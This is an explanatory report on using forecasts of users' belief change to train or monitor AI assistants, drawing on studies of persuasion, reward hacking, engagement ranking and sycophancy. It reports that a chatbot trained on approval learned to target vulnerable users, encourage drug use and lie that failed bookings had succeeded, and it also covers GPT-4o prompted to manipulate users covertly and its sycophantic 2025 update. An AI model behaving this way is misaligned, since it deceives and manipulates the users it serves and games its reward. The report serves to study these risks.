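# Training AI assistants on predictions of how they change users' beliefs: uses, risks and safeguards

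## How assistants are trained, and three uses for a forecast of belief change

A belief forecast predicts how much a message from an AI assistant will change how strongly a person believes a statement. Researchers usually measure that strength on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the difference is the belief shift. The forecaster, the model that makes the prediction, may be the assistant itself or a separate model. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) gave language models the transcript of a conversation, the statement and the person's starting rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The forecasts correlated moderately with the real changes.

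A developer could use forecasts of belief change to stop an assistant from misleading its users. A developer could also train an assistant to maximise the predicted change, which would favour persuasive replies whether or not they were true. Both are possible because training uses a single number to determine which replies become more common.

### Rewards and reward models

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a large model at this stage was given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with state governors, gambling law and notes on the calendar. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies and stops. People then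 compare replies to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and a reply and returns a number predicting how well people would like that reply.

In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the first reply scores r₁ and the second r₂, the probability that the person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). This is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when the first reply scores 1 higher, and about 88% when it scores 2 higher.

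The reward is the number that training pushes a model to increase. It often comes from a reward model, but for mathematics or code, a program can check the answer and return a 1 or a 0. A belief forecast is also one number per reply, so a developer can replace the approval score with it without changing the rest of the training process.

In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies to many questions, the reward model scores each reply, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the changes remain in the parameters, so the assistant works without the reward model when it talks to users. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the assistant's outputs differ more from those of the model they started with.

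Best-of-n selection uses the same scores without further training. The assistant drafts n replies, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. If the developer switches the reward model off, the old behaviour returns at once. The method requires n drafts for every answer, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that it works with almost any model, so people who could never retrain a model can use it. The chosen reply is always one the assistant might have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning, as Lambert points out, typically moves the outputs much further from the starting model's.

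Either method can go wrong through reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that defeat its purpose. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute the problem to compression. Developers want a reply to be true, useful, safe and suitably phrased, but the reward combines all of these into one number. Very different replies can then earn the same score. For example, a flawed scorer may rate a valid proof and a fabricated one equally, and training then shifts the model towards whichever is easier to produce.

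The score and the real quality tend to rise together at first, but later the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Lambert recounts a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human judgements in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained an assistant against one model and used the other to check the results. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer came with gains on the second. Best-of-n selection has a similar problem, since a larger n gives more chances of drawing a reply that scores well because of an error in the scorer.

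### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change someone's beliefs through communication and without force. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses this sense, which includes emotional appeals and appeals to authority as well as argument. Other writers reserve the word for honest persuasion, such as Simon (2026), who uses it in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The broad sense suits belief forecasts better because a forecast covers a changed belief however the change came about. Honest persuasion is then called rational persuasion, in which the person can see why their mind changed and, having thought it over, stands by the change.

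Deception is an attempt to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Manipulation is a broader category of influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons they can assess. A companion app can manipulate without lying, for example by playing on a user's loneliness to keep them talking. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

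Philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as manipulation. Many definitions require it to be hidden from its target, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats hiddenness as common rather than strictly necessary, since critics have offered counterexamples. Definitions of deception usually mention what the deceiver believes and intends, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) observes that such concepts are hard to apply to AI systems. A definition based on how the influence works avoids the question of what, if anything, the assistant intended. Real conversations are still hard to classify, though, because many of them mix sound reasons with manipulative ones, as *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) points out.

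Checking for false statements is not enough either, because true statements can mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. Experiments suggest that AI models can mislead people this way too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model argue for or against it. In one experiment, they told the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to use only accurate arguments. An automated fact-check rated only 5.9% of its claims for the conspiracy theories as clearly false, but belief in the theories still rose by about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. The model seems to have picked suggestive facts and left out their context. The instruction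 did help a good deal, because without it belief rose by 11.9 points.

Honest advice also changes beliefs, which is usually why people ask for it. Under the same instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against the theories. In another of the experiments, Costello and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and left it free to lie in either direction. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for a theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against one, but the difference in size was not statistically significant. Shifts of 40 points or more were more common among people who heard the case against a theory (16%) than among those who heard the case for one (7%). Treating a large shift as a warning sign will therefore flag many successful corrections of false beliefs.

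Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm, which explains why the size of a belief shift is a poor guide to whether the influence was wrong. Process harm is the wrong done to people by getting around their reasoning, whatever they end up believing. Outcome harm occurs when the influence succeeds and leaves them worse off. In experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, the researchers counted manipulative cues in the model's messages and measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. More cues did not consistently go with more change. A belief forecast predicts only one part of the outcome, the change in how a person rates one statement.

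### Penalty, monitor and target

The developer can use the forecast as a penalty by subtracting from the reward an amount that depends on the predicted harm to the user's beliefs. Training then makes harmful replies rarer. An assistant could also run the forecaster on its own drafts and discard those with bad predicted effects, which requires no retraining. For both uses, somebody has to decide which shifts count as harmful, and that requires a reference belief to compare with the forecast, such as the level of confidence that the evidence supports.

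When used as a monitor, the forecaster reads conversations, perhaps after they have ended, and flags those with worrying predicted shifts in belief for a person to review. It does not change the assistant's behaviour. Shen and colleagues argue for this kind of auditing. They found that existing detectors of manipulative language gave very little indication of how far people's beliefs had moved.

The forecast can also serve as the optimization target, with the developer rewarding the assistant for the predicted shift through reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical criminal trials before a simulated listener (a language model standing in for a person), which played the juror. The reward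 was the juror's final belief in guilt minus the initial belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. No separate forecast was necessary, because the juror reported a belief after each turn. The reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest argument, and logical appeals and misrepresentation of the evidence were both associated with larger shifts. The researchers also tried penalizing dishonest tactics that a judge model had flagged, but they did not penalize the belief change itself.

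A target of this sort can have a good purpose. Simon mentions public bodies that might want to talk people out of harmful conspiracy theories or help them quit smoking. Whether a lie counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wanted. If a health service wanted smokers to understand the risks, an assistant that invents frightening statistics has hacked the reward. A lie that gets a swindler the money he wanted is not reward hacking, because the training did what he intended.

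The penalty, the monitor and the target can all use the same forecaster. A developer who built it to subtract its output from the reward can add that output instead by changing a sign.

### Four replies about a supplement

Much depends on the rule that a developer applies to the forecast, as an invented example shows. A user asks an assistant whether a herbal supplement cures insomnia. The user is 50% confident that it does, but the evidence supports only 20%. The assistant drafts four replies, and a forecaster predicts how confident the user would be after reading each one. In this example the forecaster is always right, which is a generous assumption.

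| Reply | Forecast belief | Shift from 50 | Distance from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, with reasons | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| B: flattering and one-sided | 70 | +20 | 50 |
| C: evasive | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| D: an invented statistic against the supplement | 20 | −30 | 0 |

A company that sells the supplement wants belief as high as possible, so its rule picks B. Best-of-n selection would give this user B, while reinforcement learning would make replies like B more common for all users.

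A cautious developer might prefer the reply with the smallest predicted shift, because they think an assistant should not be changing people's beliefs. They would then choose C, which doesn't answer the user's question and leaves the user 30 points too confident. A developer who notices this might instead choose the reply predicted to bring the user's belief closest to 20, the level the evidence supports, but that reply is D, which is a lie.

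Monitoring has the same problem. A monitor that flags every shift of 20 points or more flags all three of A, B and D, because A and B move the user equally far and D moves them further. A monitor that flags only movement away from the evidence catches B but misses D.

Reply D leaves the user with exactly the right degree of confidence, but also with a belief in a statistic that does not exist. They may repeat the statistic to a friend, or drop their new view when they learn it is false. A forecaster could register this damage if someone asked it about that second belief and knew the statistic was false, but most of the work would then be fact-checking. Reply A does worse than D on distance for a harmless reason. A sensible person with some confidence in the supplement may give one reply only limited weight, and so move just part of the way.

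No rule based on the forecast alone can select A for its honesty. A developer could write a rule that happens to select A, such as choosing the reply with the forecast nearest to 30. But if the assistant had drafted a fifth reply that cited a made-up clinical trial and had the same forecast of 30, the rule could not distinguish it from A. To choose A over that reply, the developer needs to know whether each reply's claims are true and whether it gives the user reasons that they can assess.

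## How belief change is forecast, and how accurate the forecasts are

Real forecasters miss often and by wide margins, unlike the one in the supplement example, which was assumed to be always right. Their accuracy depends on where the forecast comes from and how much of the conversation the forecaster is given.

The method that takes the fewest resources is to prompt a general-purpose language model to predict the person's final belief rating. A developer who has measured the belief shifts of many real people can instead train a forecaster on that data. Researchers have done this with a reward model, using 56,283 conversations. Without such data, a developer can ask a simulated listener to rate its belief before and after it reads the reply.

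Forecasts might also use a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) describes linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on these activations. The probes identify the points in a dialogue where persuasion succeeds or fails, and they need little enough computation to run on every turn.

### Forecasts from finished conversations

Shen and colleagues tested the prompting method on PUPPET, a dataset they built from conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 adults in Britain and the United States. Each participant picked an everyday question to ask GPT-4o, which acted as an adviser. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before the conversation and again after five to ten exchanges. For example, participants who asked whether to start investing rated the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk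 investments.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions. In four, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive and was told to steer the user towards it unnoticed, using tactics such as guilt, flattery or false urgency if they fitted. The incentive was harmful in two of the four (for example, making a lonely user more dependent on the chatbot) and benign in the other two. In the last two conditions, GPT-4o gave balanced advice with no hidden aim. In half of the six conditions, GPT-4o also received the user's personal profile.

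Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting rises and falls alike. The median shift was close to zero, and the standard deviation was about 22 points. In a smaller run with 115 people and a different adviser, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ratings moved by 15.8 points on average.

Shen and colleagues then gave four language models the finished transcripts and asked each for a few sentences of reasoning and a predicted final rating. They then repeated this with the participant's profile added, including age, income, personality scores and moral values. In the table, RMSE (root-mean-square error) measures the typical size of the errors, giving extra weight to large ones. The average error is positive when the predictions were too high overall. The two error figures are for forecasts made without profiles.

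| Forecaster | Correlation without / with profile | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Average error without / with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.45 | 20.0 | 14.3 | −1.3 / −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 / 0.43 | 21.9 | 16.6 | +2.8 / +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 / 0.41 | 21.3 | 15.9 | +2.1 / +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 / 0.42 | 21.3 | 15.6 | −0.1 / −1.2 |

The forecasts contain some information, but a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in people's shifts (0.46 squared is 0.21). Ignoring the conversations and predicting the average shift for everyone would have given an RMSE of about 22, only about two points higher than the best model's.

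The models look worse on mean absolute error. A forecast that nobody would change their mind would have been off by 15.7 points on average. GPT-4o's error was a little over a point lower, DeepSeek's was the same, and the other two models' errors were slightly higher. The no-change forecast does well on this measure because typical shifts are small, but it is useless for monitoring because it gives every conversation the same score.

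Profiles improved DeepSeek's forecasts but made almost no difference to the other models'. Some of the remaining error is probably unavoidable, because people are imprecise when they rate a belief on a 100-point slider.

Existing tools for spotting manipulation did far worse. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score all the conversations using prompts from earlier research on deception, manipulative tactics and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief shift (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.14.

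The comparison somewhat favours the forecasters. They saw the starting rating, which helps by itself because someone who starts at 95 has almost no room to rise. They also had to predict the direction of the shift, whereas the researchers compared the detectors mainly with its size. One would still expect a large gap, because the detectors classify language, and a manipulative message can fail to change its reader's belief.

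All of these ratings were given right after the conversation, and Shen and colleagues did not measure beliefs again days or weeks later. A forecaster that matched the ratings perfectly would therefore predict what people report at the end of a session, which may differ from what they believe a month later.

Beliefs can slip back even within a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a statement after every message from GPT-5, which was arguing against their initial view. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest changed them sharply early on, then drifted part of the way back toward their initial view.

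### Ranking and calibration

A forecaster can correctly rank conversations by how much they shift users' beliefs and still get the sizes of the shifts wrong. If it always predicted half the real shift, its predictions would have a correlation of 1 with the real shifts but would be badly calibrated. Best-of-n selection needs only the ranking, but a penalty or an alarm threshold also depends on the sizes. With this forecaster, an alarm set to go off at a predicted shift of 20 points would not go off until the real shift reached 40.

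Shen and colleagues describe GPT-4o as under-predicting belief change, and Gemini and Llama as over-predicting it. They base these labels on the average errors in the table, in which positive and negative errors offset each other. A model that exaggerated every rise and fall equally could therefore have an average error of zero. The averages show whether the predicted final ratings were too high or too low overall, but they are weaker evidence of whether a model overstates how far people move.

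A developer with enough human data can correct errors of scale by fitting a line that converts raw forecasts into realistic ones. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the best such line would reduce Llama's RMSE from 21.9 to about 20.2. GPT-4o's RMSE would hardly change, since 20.0 is already close to the lowest value possible with a correlation of 0.46. Reducing the error further would require better information about whose beliefs will change and in which direction, which rescaling cannot provide.

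The correlation of 0.46 also doesn't measure how well GPT-4o would rank several drafts meant for the same person. The PUPPET figures come from different people discussing different statements from different starting points. Some of what made their belief shifts predictable, such as the starting rating, would be the same for every draft, so an assistant choosing between drafts has to rely on differences in the text alone.

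### Simulated listeners compared with real people

Simulating people with a language model can predict average effects very well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants' answers in 70 survey experiments run on nationally representative samples of Americans. Across 476 effects, the correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. However, these effects are averages over many participants, so individual quirks cancel out, which doesn't happen in a forecast for one user.

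Two studies from 2026 tested simulations of individual listeners. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their views again on a five-point scale. Six language models then simulated each participant, using a prompt that included the person's demographic details, personality scores and starting view.

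In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) built similar "digital twins" of 341 people from an earlier experiment and ran them on 12 models. In that experiment, participants rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw others' ratings, and could then revise their answers.

Neither set of models could accurately infer people's starting views. In the study by Proma and colleagues, the highest correlation between a twin's initial rating and the real person's was 0.31. When Pohl and colleagues made their six models guess the starting views, all six produced final views that differed systematically from people's. With the real starting views, five of the six showed no clear overall bias in either direction. Demographic and personality details made no consistent difference, as in PUPPET. A developer who wants to use a simulated listener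 therefore has to find out what the user believes first, and this information is often unavailable to an assistant in ordinary use.

Even when the models started from the right point, their ratings changed differently from people's. Most people kept their original view after reading the comments, and those who changed tended to change a lot. The models more often made small changes, and their ratings clustered near the middle of the scale. GPT-5-Mini's average was only 0.01 points from the human average on the five-point scale, but its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points, the second largest of the six models. A simulated listener of this kind would tend to miss the rare large shifts that are most important for a safety monitor to catch.

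The twins in Proma and colleagues' study changed their views more than the people they were imitating, and the two sets of changes correlated only weakly. The twins were also more conformist. Among people, the gap between a person's own view and the average view around them correlated at about 0.32 with how that person changed. The correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and around 0.5 for several. Participants saw only other people's ratings, so this result is about yielding to a crowd and provides little evidence about responding to arguments.

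Judging which arguments will persuade is harder still. Pohl and colleagues asked people and models to rank the three comments by how convincing they were, and the models' rankings were unrelated to people's. People also disagreed with one another, so there may have been little consensus for a model to predict.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) reports a larger test using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite challenges and publicly mark the replies that changed their mind. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies to the same posts, one marked as successful and one not, and asked eight models about each reply separately. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of those errors may be due to mislabelled data, since a reply can go unmarked because the poster never read it.

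The most receptive model accepted about 80% of the replies and the most resistant about a third, but the models agreed with one another much more than with people. People favoured replies that introduced new material and sounded confident, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. All eight were more likely to say that a reply had failed when asked to predict the poster's reaction than when asked to play the poster. A developer could therefore get a different forecast from the same model by rewording the request.

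Moore and colleagues found a cruder fault by testing a persuader that only repeated, turn after turn, that the statement was true or that it was false. When a plainly prompted language model played the listener, its belief moved about 8 points more on a 100-point scale with this persuader than with GPT-5, which gave reasons. In one case about internet censorship, repetition alone moved the simulated listener's belief by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments for the same side moved it by less than one.

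The repeater ranked second of six persuaders by effect on this listener, ahead of four of the five leading language models tested. A reward based on such a listener would favour repetition over argument.

### Giving simulated listeners explicit rules

One possible fix is to update beliefs with a formula instead of a language model. Moore and colleagues built a listener around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with rules for how a change in one affects the others. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention span might support the belief that social media are making people stupid. A language model splits the persuader's message into separate claims and estimates which beliefs each claim is relevant to. The formula then updates the network's probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits the result.

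The repeater moved this listener about 7 points less than GPT-5 did and fell to last place in the ranking. A language model judge scored this listener's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people's and 65 for the plainly prompted listener's.

Although the network looked more human than the plain listener, it was not appreciably better at predicting individual people's beliefs. For one statement, the researchers compared each simulated listener's final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar positions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for the plain listener. Using another real person with similar starting beliefs as the forecast gave an error of 0.151. Much of the difference in how people react may therefore not be predictable from their starting beliefs.

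Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took equations from psychology and economics and instructed language models to follow them. One of these, Grether's model, adapts the standard rule for updating a probability. When there are two possibilities, such as guilt and innocence, it can be written as:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

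The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty than if the defendant were innocent. Setting both α and β to 1 gives the standard Bayesian rule. Suppose a juror starts at 50%, which is odds of 1, and hears evidence with a strength of 4. A Bayesian juror moves to odds of 4, or 80%. A cautious juror with a β of 0.5 moves to odds of 2, or 67%, and an impressionable one with a β of 2 moves to odds of 16, or 94%.

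Large models could roughly follow such rules from a prompt, but small ones could not. Cheng and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train three small models, rewarding them for answers close to the equation's. The models' errors fell by an average of 26.5% on parameter values outside the range used in training. These errors were measured against the equations, which may or may not describe a given person.

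The researchers made one comparison with real decisions, using records of 56,623 cases at the Old Bailey, London's historical criminal court. They estimated α and β for the judge in each session and put those values in the prompt. The stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 5% to 9% better with these values than with a description of the judge's persona. The gain is modest and depends on having a record of the person's past decisions. A verdict is also very different from a change in a user's confidence after a chat.

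### Forecasting before the reply is sent

An assistant meant to limit its influence on a user's beliefs needs the forecast before the user sees its reply. Every forecast in PUPPET was made afterwards, from a transcript that included the user's messages. Those messages can partly reveal how the user's belief changed, for example when the user writes that the adviser has a good point or keeps objecting.

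The tests on ChangeMyView are closer to what an assistant would face, because the models saw only the post and a reply to it, and they did little better than guessing. The simulations by Hewitt and colleagues also used no reader's reaction, yet they predicted average effects well. An advance forecast may therefore predict a message's effect on readers in general fairly well, but its effect on a particular user poorly. That could be enough for a developer comparing two versions of an assistant, but it would not protect an unusually suggestible person.

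PUPPET offers little evidence that a model has special insight into its own influence. GPT-4o was both the adviser and the most accurate forecaster, but its correlation was only slightly higher than Llama's, and the prompt called the adviser an AI assistant without saying that it was GPT-4o. GPT-4o slightly underestimated the final ratings that followed its own conversations, but it made those forecasts from finished transcripts, with the same information as the other three models.

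Models can predict their own behaviour to some extent. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models how they would respond to a prompt, such as whether their answer would be an odd or even number or what its second character would be, then ran the prompt to check. Training on such questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on types of task it had not trained on. Each model also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a different model did after training on the same facts about that behaviour. For example, Llama 3 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour.

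Predicting a model's own output is a different skill from predicting a listener's beliefs. A model might answer a question about its own output by computing the output internally and then inspecting it. It cannot learn the listener's beliefs this way because they are not inside the model. Self-prediction could still help in a long conversation, where the belief shift depends partly on what the assistant will say later. But Binder and colleagues found that models struggled to predict their own longer outputs, such as stories, and an extended conversation is likely to be at least as hard.

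A model that is good at persuading people may not be good at forecasting how their beliefs will change. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared people with OpenAI's o3 model at persuading a target to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to disclose. The first target was a program that responded only to facts relevant to its assigned values. When o3 could see the program's values and which facts it already had, it did very well. When o3 had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions. When the targets were real people, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, although the advantage was statistically significant only when it could see information about the target. Fluent, general-purpose arguments seem to work on many people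 even when the persuader lacks an accurate picture of what any of them thinks.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which an assistant records a forecast of how its draft will change the reader's belief, sends the draft, and researchers then measure the change. Researchers could run this test on the platform built by Moore, Goodman and colleagues, which already collects a rating after every message from the persuader. They would log a forecast just before each message and compare it with the measured shift. They would have to account for the effect of the ratings, since asking people repeatedly what they believe can change how they answer.

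## What happened when systems were trained on engagement and approval

Forecasts of belief change are a recent idea, but companies have optimized products for other predicted human responses for more than a decade. Video sites have predicted what people will watch, and chatbot developers have predicted which replies users will like. Their experience shows what a system can learn when its target is a prediction about people.

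### Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Most large social media platforms decide what to show each user by predicting engagement, meaning actions such as clicking, commenting or watching to the end. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected evidence from a workshop with people from seven platforms. The core of the usual formula is a weighted sum, which in simplified form looks like this:

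score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

P(click) is the predicted probability that this user will click on this post, and the company chooses the weights. The feed shows high-scoring posts first, much as best-of-n selection picks the highest-scoring reply, except that other people wrote the posts.

This kind of ranking keeps people on the platform. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds ordered mainly by time instead. Over the next three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

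YouTube found early that the choice of which user action to predict strongly affects what a system recommends. Until March 2012, it recommended videos according to how many clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) likened this to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel. A misleading title or thumbnail could get clicks from people who left seconds later, so the company began to favour videos that people kept watching. Businessworld reports that views fell by almost 20% in a day, but watch time rose and most of the videos with misleading titles and thumbnails started to disappear.

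Watch time was flawed too, because people can spend an hour on something and feel bad about it afterwards. According to Social Media Today, YouTube now sends millions of surveys a month to find out what viewers value. It also trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Like a belief forecaster, this model predicts what people would say if asked. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its predictions and real survey answers was typically only about 0.2.

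In 2018, Facebook changed its feed to promote what it called meaningful social interactions, which it measured largely through comments, shares and reactions. The company later surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users of the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. In another test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Internal analyses also found that highly engaging posts about politics and health tended to be low quality. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

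These results leave open whether engagement ranking gives people what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this with 806 American Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told to treat the two sets differently.

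The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Participants also felt worse about the other side after reading them, by 0.17. When participants were asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like these, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they preferred the recent tweets by 0.18 when the tweets were political.

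Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, so asking people what they want to see does not guarantee a balanced picture of the world. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds. The simulation could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a platform with more to choose from might do better.

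It is uncertain whether such effects last. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically moved broad measures such as polarization and well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. But the experiments behind that figure compare individual users, so they would miss any effect that ranking has on everyone at once by changing what people post.

### Chatbots selected to keep people talking

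Chai Research applied the same approach to a chatbot app in which people talk to characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on its users' behaviour, without paying anyone to label replies. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation after a given reply, another whether they would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third whether both would happen.

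Chai used these models for best-of-n selection, in which the chatbot generated four drafts of each reply and sent the one the reward model scored highest. In a 30-day test on new users, the company compared the chatbot using each reward model with the same chatbot using none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
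| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase would raise that to 13. The model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so the choice of proxy mattered, as it had at YouTube.

The reward models in this test had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of the chatbot they steered. Explicit ratings were much less useful. Users gave 84% of rated messages the maximum of four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. Irvine and colleagues measured engagement throughout and did not test whether the extra conversation was good for users or changed their beliefs.

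### Training on simulated approval

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seem like a safer training target than time spent, because they at least record an opinion. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested training on such ratings with simulated users. In each round, a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked to language models playing users, who then rated its replies. The chatbot was updated using these ratings as the reward before the next round began.

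In each conversation, the user wanted support for a harmful habit, asked for advice on whether to try something risky, asked political questions, or wanted to book a ticket. In the booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see.

The chatbot had already been through safety training, but it began behaving harmfully within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement, and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it often told the user that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down.

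In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-style conversations with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users would approve of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details of their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the others appropriate advice. The result held even when the vulnerable users were no longer described as gullible.

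Suppose, as a simplification, that the vulnerable 2% of users approve only of harmful replies and everyone else approves only of good ones. A chatbot that always behaves well gets 98% approval, one that always behaves badly gets 2%, and one that behaves badly only with the vulnerable users gets 100%. Training on approval therefore rewards targeting those users, and a developer watching average approval would see only a small improvement.

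The usual checks did not reliably catch the problem. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training material, sometimes improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of their trips, which the filter was worse at recognising.

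All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many real people would reward such replies. It does show that a model can learn through training to identify these users even if they are few, provided that something in the conversation distinguishes them from others.

### The GPT-4o update

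A few months later, OpenAI added real users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and finished releasing the updated version on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes, including changes to the assistant's memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the ratings.

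The account gives more detail on why nobody stopped the release. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. The user trial was not an independent check, because it measured much the same thing that the new reward had encouraged. In an earlier statement, quoted on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and will block launches over problems of this kind even when the user figures look good.

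### What users approve of in real conversations

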